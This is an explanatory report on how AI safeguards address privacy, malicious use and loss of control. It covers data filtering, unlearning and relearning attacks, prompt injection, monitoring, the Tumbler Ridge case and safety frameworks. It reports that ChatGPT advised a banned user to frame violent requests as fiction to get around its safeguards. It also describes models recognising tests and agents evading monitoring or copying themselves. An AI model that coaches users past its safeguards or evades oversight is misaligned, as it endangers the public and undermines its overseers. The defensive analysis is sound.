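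The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats, as an attacker might. The models still showed substantial resistance after up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. By comparison, attackers usually need only a few hundred steps to undo safeguards that developers add after training.

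This is a very good result for a safeguard in a model anyone can modify. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text used in the original training, and a well-funded attacker could use far more. The tests also used multiple-choice questions about harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, not laboratory work.

Filtering training data doesn't stop a model from using a document that somebody gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it. An agent with a search tool may therefore be able to look up what its developer removed.

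Personal information is harder to filter than virology because it occurs all over the web. Software can recognise a telephone number by its pattern, but it may not detect that "the woman above the bakery has stopped her chemotherapy" identifies someone. Filtering, like differential privacy, does little to prevent inferences from general knowledge.

Filtering training data probably helps least against loss of control. A developer could leave out descriptions of its safety tests so that a model is less likely to recognise one, but a system capable of escaping human control could probably work out much of what was missing.

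### Unlearning

Sometimes a developer discovers only after training that its model outputs a private address. Training a new model without the address would be extremely expensive, so the developer may instead try *unlearning*, which is an attempt to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. The developer prepares a *forget set* of text containing the knowledge to remove and a *retain set* representing the knowledge to keep. Most methods then fine-tune the model to predict the forget set worse while still predicting the retain set well.

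The model may then appear to have forgotten, but the knowledge often returns with a little more training. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a test that Deeb and Roger published in 2024. If a model had unlearned 100 facts, for example, an attacker would retrain it on 50 of them and test it on the other 50. With the best unlearning methods of the time, such attacks recovered more than 88% of the knowledge. The attacker never supplied the tested facts, so they must still have been in the model.

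According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026), such attacks can succeed with a small amount of data, and examples in the prompt can work without any retraining. A company can also undo its own unlearning by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated text sometimes brings the knowledge back. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this to sentence structure. If that is right, a customer who fine-tunes a model on staff biographies could revive its ability to complete similarly structured sentences about people it was supposed to forget.

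These results suggest that unlearning usually suppresses knowledge without removing it, as described in *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026). The paper also found that the durability of unlearning depends on which parameters the developer changes, not only on how much the parameters change overall.

Better methods may exist. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) tested one called JensUn by retraining a model after it had unlearned several topics. On three topics left out of the retraining, the model answered 5% of questions correctly after 200 steps and 15% after 1,000. Both figures are far below the 88% in the other test, which used different facts and measures. But accuracy rose with more retraining, and the filtered biology models withstood up to 10,000 steps, so it is too early to call this removal permanent.

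How much the weakness matters depends on who can modify the model. Most users of a commercial chatbot can't retrain it, so suppression may be enough to keep a woman's address from a stranger. In an open-weight model, suppression offers little protection against a determined attacker. It would offer even less against a system that could retrain itself or build its own successor.

Unlearning can also create a privacy problem. To make a model forget thousands of private addresses, the company needs a list of them, and a thief could get the addresses from that list much more easily than from the model.

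### Protecting the weights

A model's trained parameters, or *weights*, are stored in computer files that someone can steal. The thief could then run the model without monitoring, fine-tune it to stop it refusing requests, and search it for memorised personal details as often as they liked.

Companies can encrypt a model's weights, restrict which employees and programs may read them, and limit how fast data can leave the servers. Anthropic adopted such speed limits in 2025. If the weights take up one terabyte and the servers can send out only one gigabyte an hour, copying everything would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. That would give the security team a reasonable chance of noticing.

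The same limit would slow a misaligned system that tried to copy itself to outside computers. Weight security therefore helps against both malicious people and loss of control. It does less for privacy, because much of the personal information an AI company holds is in stored conversations, which need separate protection.

Keeping weights secret still has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't examine the model for hidden aims or loyalties, and exclusive access to a very capable model could make a coup easier.

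### Limiting what agents can access

Security engineers follow the rule of *least privilege*, which gives a program only the access it needs for its current task. An agent that can't read a user's medical history while booking a table can't reveal it to the restaurant.

Least privilege also limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the agent follows them when it reads the text. A hidden instruction to forward all the user's messages will fail if the agent can read messages but cannot send anything.

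The strictest limit for preventing loss of control is to isolate the AI system completely from other computers. The attack on Hugging Face shows how important it is that the isolation works. But even imperfect limits can help by making an escape slower and easier to notice.

Restricting an agent's access also makes it less useful. The agent could ask permission each time it needs more access, but someone who has approved 50 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it.

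### Monitoring use

Monitoring means recording what people ask a model to do, and what the model does, to find signs of harm. It can reveal a stalker searching for a former partner, an attack split into harmless-looking tasks across several accounts, or an agent doing things nobody asked for. Some developers also monitor the reasoning that models write before acting.

The table summarises what each safeguard does for each risk. The ratings are judgments based on the evidence above, and no comparable measurements exist across the rows.

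| Safeguard | Privacy violations | Malicious use | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Removes details that software can recognise, but doesn't stop inference | Strong for specialised knowledge, unless the user supplies it | Weak, because a capable system could work out or look up what is missing |
| Unlearning | Hides details from ordinary users, but the company needs a list of them | Weak if attackers can retrain the model | Weak |
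| Protecting weights | Prevents unlimited searches for memorised details | Strong against theft, but irrelevant to open-weight models | Slows a system that tries to copy itself |
| Limiting agents' access | Strong, because an agent can't leak what it can't read | Reduces the damage a hijacked agent can do | Strong while the isolation holds |
| Monitoring use | Can expose a stalker, but requires examining everyone's conversations | Good for repeated patterns, poor for rare single messages | Can reveal agents that go beyond their task |

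Monitoring is the only safeguard in the table that reduces one risk while directly increasing another. The increase is small when a company monitors its own agents in internal tests, because no customer's messages are involved, but much larger when the company is looking for a few dangerous people among hundreds of millions of users.

### The arithmetic of rare threats

Suppose 1,000 out of a billion conversations are malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 990 malicious conversations and about a million others, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for about 50 people.

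A company can reduce this work by having a slower, more accurate model check the flagged conversations again, so that people read only those it also classifies as dangerous. Suppose this model keeps 95% of the malicious conversations it checks and 1% of the innocent ones, and human reviewers then keep 90% of the malicious conversations they read and 2% of the innocent ones.

| Point in the process | Malicious conversations | Innocent conversations | Share that is malicious |
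|---|---|---|---|
| Before monitoring | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| After the classifier | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| After the slower model | about 940 | about 10,000 | 8.6% |
| After human review | about 846 | about 200 | 81% |

The extra review makes the final flags much more reliable. But each check misses some malicious conversations, 154 in total, and the police could still visit about 200 innocent people. Employees have also read the conversations of about 10,000 innocent people, who may never find out.

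The result depends on the slower model making different mistakes from the classifier. If both misclassify crime fiction, the slower model might keep 20% of the innocent conversations instead of 1%, and people would have to read 200,000 of them.

Reviewers often need to read a person's other conversations to judge one accurately, which means a greater loss of privacy. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, says in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* that current technology can't reliably distinguish a novelist working out a murder from someone planning one. He thinks a credible threat becomes visible only in a person's behaviour over several sessions. If reviewers looked at 100 earlier conversations for each of the 10,000 innocent people, they would read another million conversations.

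It is less clear whether the first, automatic check violates privacy. Under contextual integrity, much depends on who receives the information, and nobody receives it if the software immediately discards a harmless conversation. But a company that can search a billion conversations for planned murders can also search them for criticism of the government. Users have to trust the company's present intentions and those of whoever might control the system later.

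### Studying use without identifying users

Some monitoring can look at groups of conversations instead of individual ones. Anthropic described an early system for this, called Clio, in December 2024. A model notes the topic of each conversation, and software groups conversations with similar notes. Another model writes a title and a short description for each group and leaves out private details. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations. Staff can then see, without reading what anyone wrote, that many people want help with tax forms, for example.

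Anthropic later used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work. In a 2025 OpenAI study of ChatGPT, models classified the messages so that researchers did not have to read them. The same year, researchers at Google proposed Urania, which adds differential privacy to the grouping and the descriptions, so its protection doesn't depend on a model leaving out names.

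Such systems can help detect organised misuse. If 500 accounts send nearly identical requests for fake product reviews, they will probably form a visible group. But the system is designed to hide very small groups, so it will not reveal a single person planning a murder.

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, including an alarm, and better engineering can't remove that limit. Suppose a system protects each user with ε = 1 and δ = 0, and raises an alarm 0.1% of the time when a particular user has written nothing dangerous. If he then describes a planned attack, the probability of an alarm can rise to at most 0.27% (0.1% × e). Catching him 99% of the time with the same rate of false alarms would require an ε of at least 6.9, the natural logarithm of 990. At that level, one result could multiply an observer's odds that a guess about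 him is right by 990, which leaves him hardly any privacy.

A company can use group analysis to spot a new kind of fraud and work out which classifiers to build. To find one dangerous person, it still has to look at individuals and decide what to do about them.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to report

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Employees reviewed the account, and the company closed it but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, and then herself. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), the victims included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

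The classifier and the first part of the human review had worked, and the dispute is about what should have happened next. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. OpenAI's rule required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company decided that the account did not meet it. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company limits such reports because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting raises privacy concerns.

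OpenAI has since changed its rule. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote that a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would report the shooter's account to police if it found it today. The company had begun revising its criteria "several months ago", but Global News could not get an exact date (*OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*). If the looser criteria were already in force before the shooting, OpenAI evidently did not apply them to accounts it had already closed.

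After OpenAI closed the attacker's account, she opened a second one, which the company found only after her name became public. *Mother Jones*, which did not disclose its sources, reported that ChatGPT then advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent requests as fiction. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on that report, according to CityNews' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). A company that bans a dangerous user without telling anyone may lose track of that user without reducing the risk to others.

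British Columbia's premier, David Eby, believes a report could have prevented the killings, which is possible but uncertain. *Lo dicho a la inteligencia artificial puede llegar a la policía*, an opinion article in Diario Las Américas, points out that the police already knew the attacker. They had removed guns from her home about two years earlier and returned them to their legal owner. The main weapons used in the attack were not among those guns. Still, evidence that she was planning violence might have led the police to act differently this time.

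One terrible case can't determine the right threshold, since people know about it only because of how it ended. Suppose 1,000 accounts a year look as alarming as hers and one of the owners goes on to kill. Reporting all of them would give the police one chance to prevent the attack, but also lead to 999 unnecessary investigations. Many people would accept that to save eight lives, but fewer would if the ratio were one in a million. The public doesn't have the figures needed to estimate the ratio, though OpenAI probably has some of them.

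OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The number alone doesn't show whether the new criteria are too loose or too strict. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. To be useful, that report would need to include how many accounts reviewers considered and how many referrals the police found justified.

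Eby wants a national minimum standard for reporting, so that companies can't set their own. Global News reports that Canada's privacy law doesn't require private companies to report troubling behaviour to the police. Canada's government introduced a bill in June 2026 to create a digital regulator with powers over chatbots. According to CNA's *Canada's move to rein in AI chatbots*, officials expect the bill to take a year to pass and the regulator another 18 months to set up, so the regulator may not be operating before the end of 2028.

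Opponents of mandatory reporting fear that it would turn chatbots into a surveillance system. Diario Las Américas argues that a teenager writing a story about a shooting and a killer planning one can type exactly the same sentences. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University quoted by TechCentral.ie, warns that biased classifiers could flag members of minority groups more often. People might also stop telling chatbots about violent or suicidal thoughts, which would give chatbots fewer chances to direct them to help.

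The nearest legal comparison is with therapists, who in some places must warn others about a patient's credible threats. British Columbia and many of the victims' families are suing OpenAI in California. OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have to meet the standard set for therapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Sharma also sees an important difference, since therapists, unlike AI companies, have professional training in assessing threats.

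The comparison with therapists is a weak reason to examine everybody's conversations, because a therapist has a few dozen patients and knows them personally. It is a much stronger reason to report a user to the police once employees have read her conversation and considered it dangerous enough to close her account, because she has already lost her privacy to the company. A duty to report that applied only to these cases would require no new searching, although it might tempt companies to review fewer conversations.

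Secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether OpenAI's original decision was reasonable. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company would not give the conversations to the provincial government. British Columbia's privacy commissioner, whose role is to protect privacy, ordered the disclosure of documents about OpenAI's practices and its exchanges with the attacker. The company is challenging the order in court.

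### Identity checks

Companies would need less monitoring if they knew who their users were. They can require proof of identity or employment before unlocking a dangerous capability, as Anthropic does for security professionals.

In the earlier cybersecurity example, the classifier missed 50 of 1,000 malicious requests and wrongly blocked 19,980 legitimate ones. If the company exempts verified users from the classifier, and they make 90% of the legitimate requests, wrongly blocked requests fall by 90%, to 1,998. But if criminals verified with stolen or false identities make 50 of the malicious requests, all 50 get through. The classifier also misses about 48 of the other 950, so the total that gets through nearly doubles, to about 98. Continued monitoring of verified users could catch some of these criminals, but would further reduce users' privacy.

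An identity check also links a real name to everything the user writes. A leak of these records would be far worse than a leak of pseudonymous conversations, because nobody would need to work out who the users were. One solution is for a separate organisation to check a user's documents and tell the AI company only that she is, for example, a qualified biologist. The organisation could keep her name and release it only under a court order. This keeps her name from the AI company, but it creates another database that needs protection.

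Age limits raise the same problem for ordinary users. Rijo reports that OpenAI will withhold practical details about weapons from teenagers even when they show no violent intent. To apply this rule, the company must either ask users for proof of age or infer their age from what they write. The same ability to infer personal details from text makes anonymous posts risky. The Tumbler Ridge attacker was 18 at the time of the shooting, so a limit for under-18s would no longer have applied to her.

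Identity checks may help a little against loss of control. An escaped agent would need accounts and rented computers to keep running, and these would be harder to get if every provider required proof that a real person was responsible. A very capable system might get around the checks by stealing an identity or paying somebody to lend one.

### Open-weight models

Running a model on your own computers protects privacy during use better than any promise in a company's terms of service, because you don't have to trust a company with your conversations. A hospital can use an open-weight model to summarise medical records without sending them anywhere, and a journalist can analyse leaked documents without revealing them to a technology firm.

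Running an open-weight model on one's own hardware lets a hospital keep its data private, but it also helps criminals, because nobody can monitor what users do, close their accounts or report them. Refusals and classifiers offer little protection, because a user can fine-tune the model to stop refusing and leave the classifiers out.

Monitoring closed models becomes less valuable if criminals can easily switch to open-weight models. In the billion-conversation example, human reviewers ended up with 846 malicious conversations and 200 innocent ones. If half of the malicious users switched, the reviewers would find only 423 malicious conversations, but just as many innocent people would lose their privacy. But not everyone will switch. After losing her first account, the Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another with the same company, although she could have downloaded a model that nobody monitored.

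Switching also means accepting a less capable model, at least for a while. AISI estimates that two leading Chinese open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests that identity checks and monitoring can keep a new hacking ability from most criminals for roughly that long. This gives defenders some time to repair their software, but if the gap in biology were similar, it wouldn't be enough time to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide.

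Releasing a model's weights makes loss of control harder to reverse. If a closed model turns out to have dangerous aims, its developer can withdraw it, but nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model. On the other hand, independent researchers can inspect an open model for such aims, and wide access makes it harder for one company or government to monopolize powerful AI.

These advantages and dangers depend on what the model can do. A small model that summarises documents well and has no unusual skill in biology or hacking offers most of the privacy benefit with little of the risk. For a more capable model, filtering the training data is the best-tested protection that remains after release. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with documents supplied in the prompt, every defence they tested failed, and a developer cannot tell when somebody tries this on a downloaded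 model.

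## How one safety programme can cover all three

Data protection authorities enforce privacy law, police and company investigators pursue malicious users, and AI developers have written their own rules for the most serious risks, including loss of control. A single programme could leave these bodies separate, but it would have to get them to share what they learn and make someone responsible for harms that none of them covers.

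### The present division of labour

Europe's main privacy law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, to use personal data. People can ask it to erase their data and can claim compensation for harm. If a security failure exposes personal data, the company normally has 72 hours from discovering it to tell the regulator. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

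These rules suit a stolen database better than an AI model. If an assistant correctly infers from a woman's shopping that she is pregnant, the company may have used her data unlawfully, but the 72-hour deadline does not apply because there was no security failure. Her right to erasure is also hard to enforce once training has stored her details in a model's parameters, because unlearning is unreliable.

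Neither criminal law nor an AI company's threat team can deal with malicious use alone. Criminal law punishes malicious users, usually after they have hurt someone, and the police can't see what people type into a chatbot. The threat team can see it and close an account within minutes, but it can't arrest anyone or stop the same person from using another company's model.

Developers have written *frontier safety frameworks* for the most serious risks. These list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has them. The table compares the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

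| Capability | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Helping novices make known biological or chemical weapons | Helping people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction | Giving attackers significant help with weapons of mass destruction |
| Hacking | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | No fixed threshold | Giving attackers significant help with severe cyberattacks |
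| AI research | Speeding up research as much as a skilled assistant for every researcher would | Doing all the work of a junior remote researcher | Greatly accelerating or automating AI research |
| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Changing people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale |
| Privacy | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

In these versions, the thresholds for AI research come closest to addressing superintelligence. They are meant to give warning before AI systems can improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

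Companies write these thresholds themselves and can change them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) observe in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that some companies revised their frameworks when models crossed the earlier thresholds or new regulations took effect. Revising a threshold may be sensible, because the early ones were partly guesses, but thresholds give outsiders little protection if companies change them when a model reaches them.

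The lack of a privacy threshold is understandable, since a weak model can leak a telephone number as easily as a strong one. But some privacy risks grow with capability. The agents that matched forum accounts to real people had to search and reason well, and developers can measure these skills before release. A framework could, for example, require stronger safeguards once a model can identify half of a test group of pseudonymous users at 99% precision for less than a dollar each.

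The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a similar gap. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires developers always to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights, so a very large privacy failure could count. But each developer decides what level of risk is acceptable, and a leak that affects one person is still a matter for the GDPR.

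### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus is the fullest attempt so far at a common research agenda. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff of competing American and Chinese companies. Its steering committee includes Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. It divides research into four areas:

- *Risk assessment* measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by comparing what people can do with and without a model.
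- *Development* covers work before release. Researchers specify how a system should behave, check that this is what people need, build the system and test whether it meets the specification.
- *Control* means monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong.
- *Societal resilience* prepares everyone else for failures, for example by repairing software faster or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

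Resilience became a separate area in 2026 because more and more incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Bengio and colleagues report, for example, that new AI models raised the number of weaknesses found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. A developer can make its model refuse harmful requests, but that doesn't repair the software. Finding the weaknesses helps defenders only if someone fixes them before attackers exploit them.

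A separate note in the report applies the research to seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. Malicious use is the main subject of the first three and a large part of the sixth. No area is devoted to privacy.

Image-based abuse is the closest to a privacy concern. Bengio and colleagues cite a Unicef estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries said someone had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes within a year. The proposed research would remove abusive material from training data and make it harder to restore a model's ability to undress people in photos. It would not prevent an assistant from revealing a user's illness to her landlord.

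The main report mentions privacy in three other places. The section on risk assessment lists it, in a single word, as one of nine topics on which researchers might study AI's current effects. This is the only one of the three mentions that treats a loss of privacy as a harm to investigate. The sections on control and resilience mention privacy only as something to preserve while checking what computers are running or studying how people use AI.

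Scope does not easily justify omitting privacy. The agenda is not limited to catastrophes, since it also covers chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs, which usually hurt one person at a time. Privacy would also fit the agenda's structure, because researchers could measure leaks under risk assessment, use differential privacy in development, limit an assistant's memory under control, and help exposed people under resilience. Privacy may be missing because it already has its own researchers and regulators, but cybersecurity does too.

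A companion report on agents does more for privacy, although privacy isn't one of its topics. Its ten principles include giving agents only the access they need and making sure people can always stop them. It also advises companies to isolate each session and its stored data, so that agents keep behaving as they did when they were approved. Limited access and isolated sessions would prevent many leaks. But the companion report leaves out agents that work exactly as engineered while effectively pursuing misaligned goals, so it is weakest on the risk that the main report covers well.

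The Singapore Consensus gives funders a good list of research topics that its contributors agree on, but it doesn't rank them because they don't agree on which work should come first. More research would not be enough in any case. Bengio and colleagues say researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them. Companies had too little commercial reason to use those methods.

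### Do the researchers work apart?

A joint programme needs people who can work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that they don't. It uses "safety" for work on controlling AI systems and "ethics" for work on fairness, accountability and present social harms.

Researchers collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. A paper counted as pure safety or pure ethics if all its keywords came from one list. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both.

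Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. A rough calculation from their figures for each field suggests that random mixing would give about 51%. They also traced links from co-author to co-author and could connect 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher within five steps, compared with 21.5% when they assigned the labels at random.

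The method probably exaggerates the divide. An author's label depends on the keywords in her papers, including co-written ones. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher write a paper together, it counts towards both their labels and makes them more alike, so the count misses some of the collaboration between the fields. Assigning labels at random doesn't correct for this. The classification also put 51% of the 4,564 authors in the mixed group, which suggests that the fields aren't completely separate.

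Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But the figure was still 52.9% when field labels were assigned at random, so most of this concentration exists because a few people have many co-authors, whatever their field. Within five co-authorship steps, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs made up of an ethics researcher and a safety researcher. The study is good evidence that researchers mostly write papers within their own field, but weak evidence that those in one field are hard to connect to those in the other.

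The study shows even less about the three concerns. Its keyword lists put privacy under ethics, but misuse and loss of control under safety. The sample also leaves out the large computer security conferences, where much of the research on data leaks and attacks appears, so it might miss someone who studies both how models leak addresses and how criminals steal models. Repeating the study with those conferences and a separate label for each concern would show whether privacy researchers are the isolated group.

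### Earlier proposals to join the work

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that splitting the debate into near-term and long-term camps was a mistake and that the connections between them deserved more attention. One connection is that the institutions people build for today's AI will probably still exist when more capable systems arrive. A regulator that has learned to inspect chatbots for leaked data will already have staff, legal powers and access to companies if it later has to inspect a model for hidden aims.

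Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). Iluobe and Selvan (2026) summarise their concern in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, writing that such labels can conflate capability, immediacy, certainty and severity. For example, an attack with an engineered virus could happen soon and might not need superintelligence, which makes it near-term, but it is also uncertain and extreme, which people associate with long-term risks. Two researchers who disagree about its priority may disagree only about how likely it is, which evidence could help resolve.

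Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas made the most practical proposal in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people agree on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons for it. A privacy campaigner might support compulsory incident reports because victims need to know what happened to their data, while a researcher who fears loss of control might want the same reports as an early warning. The two could draft the law together without settling whether superintelligence is likely.

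This works well for measures that serve everybody, but less well for dividing a budget, because the campaigner and the researcher then have to compare the things they agreed not to discuss. A joint programme therefore needs a rule for dividing money as well as a list of shared projects.

Roytburg and Miller suggest that researchers could start with shared tests, joint conferences with mixed review panels, and methods borrowed from one another. One of their examples is a test that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats groups of people fairly. To test for all three concerns, testers could give an agent a user's private records and an ordinary task, hide a criminal's instructions in a web page it reads, and order it to stop halfway through. The agent would pass only if it kept the records private, ignored the hidden instructions and stopped when ordered.

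### A common risk register

A *risk register* lists an organisation's main risks, the person responsible for each, and the threshold at which that person must act. The table shows part of an invented register for a company that offers an assistant with a memory and agents that can use tools. A real company would have to choose its own thresholds.

| Concern | Cause | Responsible body | Measure | Threshold for action | Response time |
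|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | The assistant tells one person something another shared in confidence | Data protection officer, overseen by the data protection authority | Share of test tasks with an inappropriate disclosure | More than 1% in tests, or one confirmed leak that puts somebody in danger | Stop the leak the same day and tell the regulator within 72 hours |
| Malicious use | A customer uses an agent to break into networks | Threat team, working with the police | Success in simulated attacks compared with existing tools, and confirmed attacks | A clear gain over existing tools, or one confirmed attack | Suspend the account within an hour and warn victims within a day |
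| Loss of control | An agent evades monitoring or takes access it was refused | Head of safety, overseen by the board and an AI regulator | Attempts to evade or disable oversight per 10,000 tasks | One confirmed attempt | Pause the agent within minutes and report within five days |

The last row has the lowest threshold and the fastest response because an agent that has escaped monitoring may soon be harder to stop. The pause has to be automatic because human reviewers can't reliably react within minutes at night. Bengio and colleagues recommend keeping the controls that stop an agent outside its reach so that it can't tamper with them.

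Suppose a customer-service agent reads an email with hidden instructions and sends 5,000 customers' records to a criminal. The employee on duty checks that the agent has stopped and opens one incident record, which all three responsible people read, so she doesn't have to decide which concern the incident belongs to. The data protection officer finds out whose records were taken and tells the regulator. The threat team traces the criminal and warns other companies. The head of safety checks whether the agent only followed the wrong instructions or also tried to hide the transfer. If it hid the transfer, the third row applies too.

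Without a shared record, the company might treat this as an ordinary data breach, and nobody would look for the hidden transfer. Australian officials made a similar mistake when they handled the Medicare portal break-in only as a cybersecurity incident.

### What the concerns can share

Incident reporting is the easiest part to share. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer has to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and a serious breach of fundamental rights within 15 days. The GDPR sets a limit of 72 hours for reporting a data breach. One event could require reports to different authorities by three different dates. A single form, sent within 72 hours and updated later, would meet all three deadlines and give every authority the same facts.

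Companies also have a reason to share reports with competitors. Bengio and colleagues compare them with rival aircraft manufacturers, which pool accident data because a crash frightens passengers away from all of them. The comparison works well for accidents and known methods of attack, but less well for privacy, because a detailed report can expose the victim again. Records of what an agent did may include users' messages and are also a target for attackers. Companies should therefore remove personal details before a report leaves the team that needs those details.

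Outside audits can also cover all three concerns. Suppose it takes six weeks to arrange secure access to a model and two weeks to run each set of tests. Three separate audits would take 24 weeks, while a joint one would take 12. Bengio and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor can't copy the model and the developer can't see exactly which tests the auditor runs. This arrangement protects the developer's secrets and makes it harder to train a model just to pass the tests.

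Models can also recognise tests, which makes auditing harder for all three concerns. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, concluded that its evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 could not give reliable evidence of alignment, because the model's outputs so often included remarks about being tested. A model might also handle private information more carefully when a prompt looks like a privacy test. Methods for making tests look like ordinary use would therefore help with all three concerns, so three teams need not develop them separately.

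Security is the third thing to share, because limits on what agents can access help with all three concerns. A joint security team could settle conflicts early. If the head of safety wants to keep records of everything an agent does for a year and the data protection officer wants them deleted after a week, the team could keep the full records for a week and after that keep only the agent's actions, without the users' messages.

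Sharing one programme matters most for governments with few specialists. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that no country on the continent had a dedicated AI safety institute. They propose a single African institute, an annual forum and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. A country that can pay for five experts will probably get more from one team with broad skills than from three offices with one or two people each.

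### What has to stay separate

Measures of harm should stay separate, because a combined score can hide the worst problem. Suppose the company in the example records 400 small privacy leaks, three attacks by customers and one attempt by an agent to disable monitoring, 404 events in all. The next month, leaks fall to 200, attacks stay at three and attempts to disable monitoring rise to three. The total falls to 206, so the company appears almost twice as safe. Weighting the events would help only if people agreed how many leaks are as bad as one attempt to disable monitoring, and there is no good evidence for choosing that number.

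Thresholds must differ for the same reason. A company can reasonably release an assistant that sometimes mentions a user's holiday plans to the wrong colleague, provided it fixes the fault, but it can't be as tolerant of an agent that sometimes disables its monitoring.

Legal remedies also depend on who has suffered and whether anyone can repair the damage. A victim of a privacy violation may want the company to erase her data and compensate her. A victim of fraud wants the criminal caught and the money returned. No court could offer a remedy after a permanent loss of control over a superintelligence, so the law has to help prevent one, for instance by letting a regulator stop a dangerous training run.

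Shared reporting can conflict with these remedies. Australia's AI inquiry proposed protection for companies that report incidents. That protection should cover only penalties from regulators, so that victims can still claim compensation.

### The case against a single programme

People who worry most about superintelligence may fear that a broad programme would draw effort away from it. Privacy leaks and fraud produce complaints every day, while loss of control may produce none until it is too late. A manager who assigned staff by the number of complaints would gradually move them all off work on loss of control.

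National policies offer some support for this fear. Iluobe and Selvan examined 35 speeches and official statements, along with AI strategies from 13 African countries and the African Union. The safety concerns in them were overwhelmingly near-term, such as disinformation, data privacy and cybersecurity. Concentration of power and the risks of more capable systems received little attention. Governments short of money for health and electricity might have neglected these risks under separate programmes too, but the study suggests that putting every concern under one heading doesn't guarantee attention to all of them.

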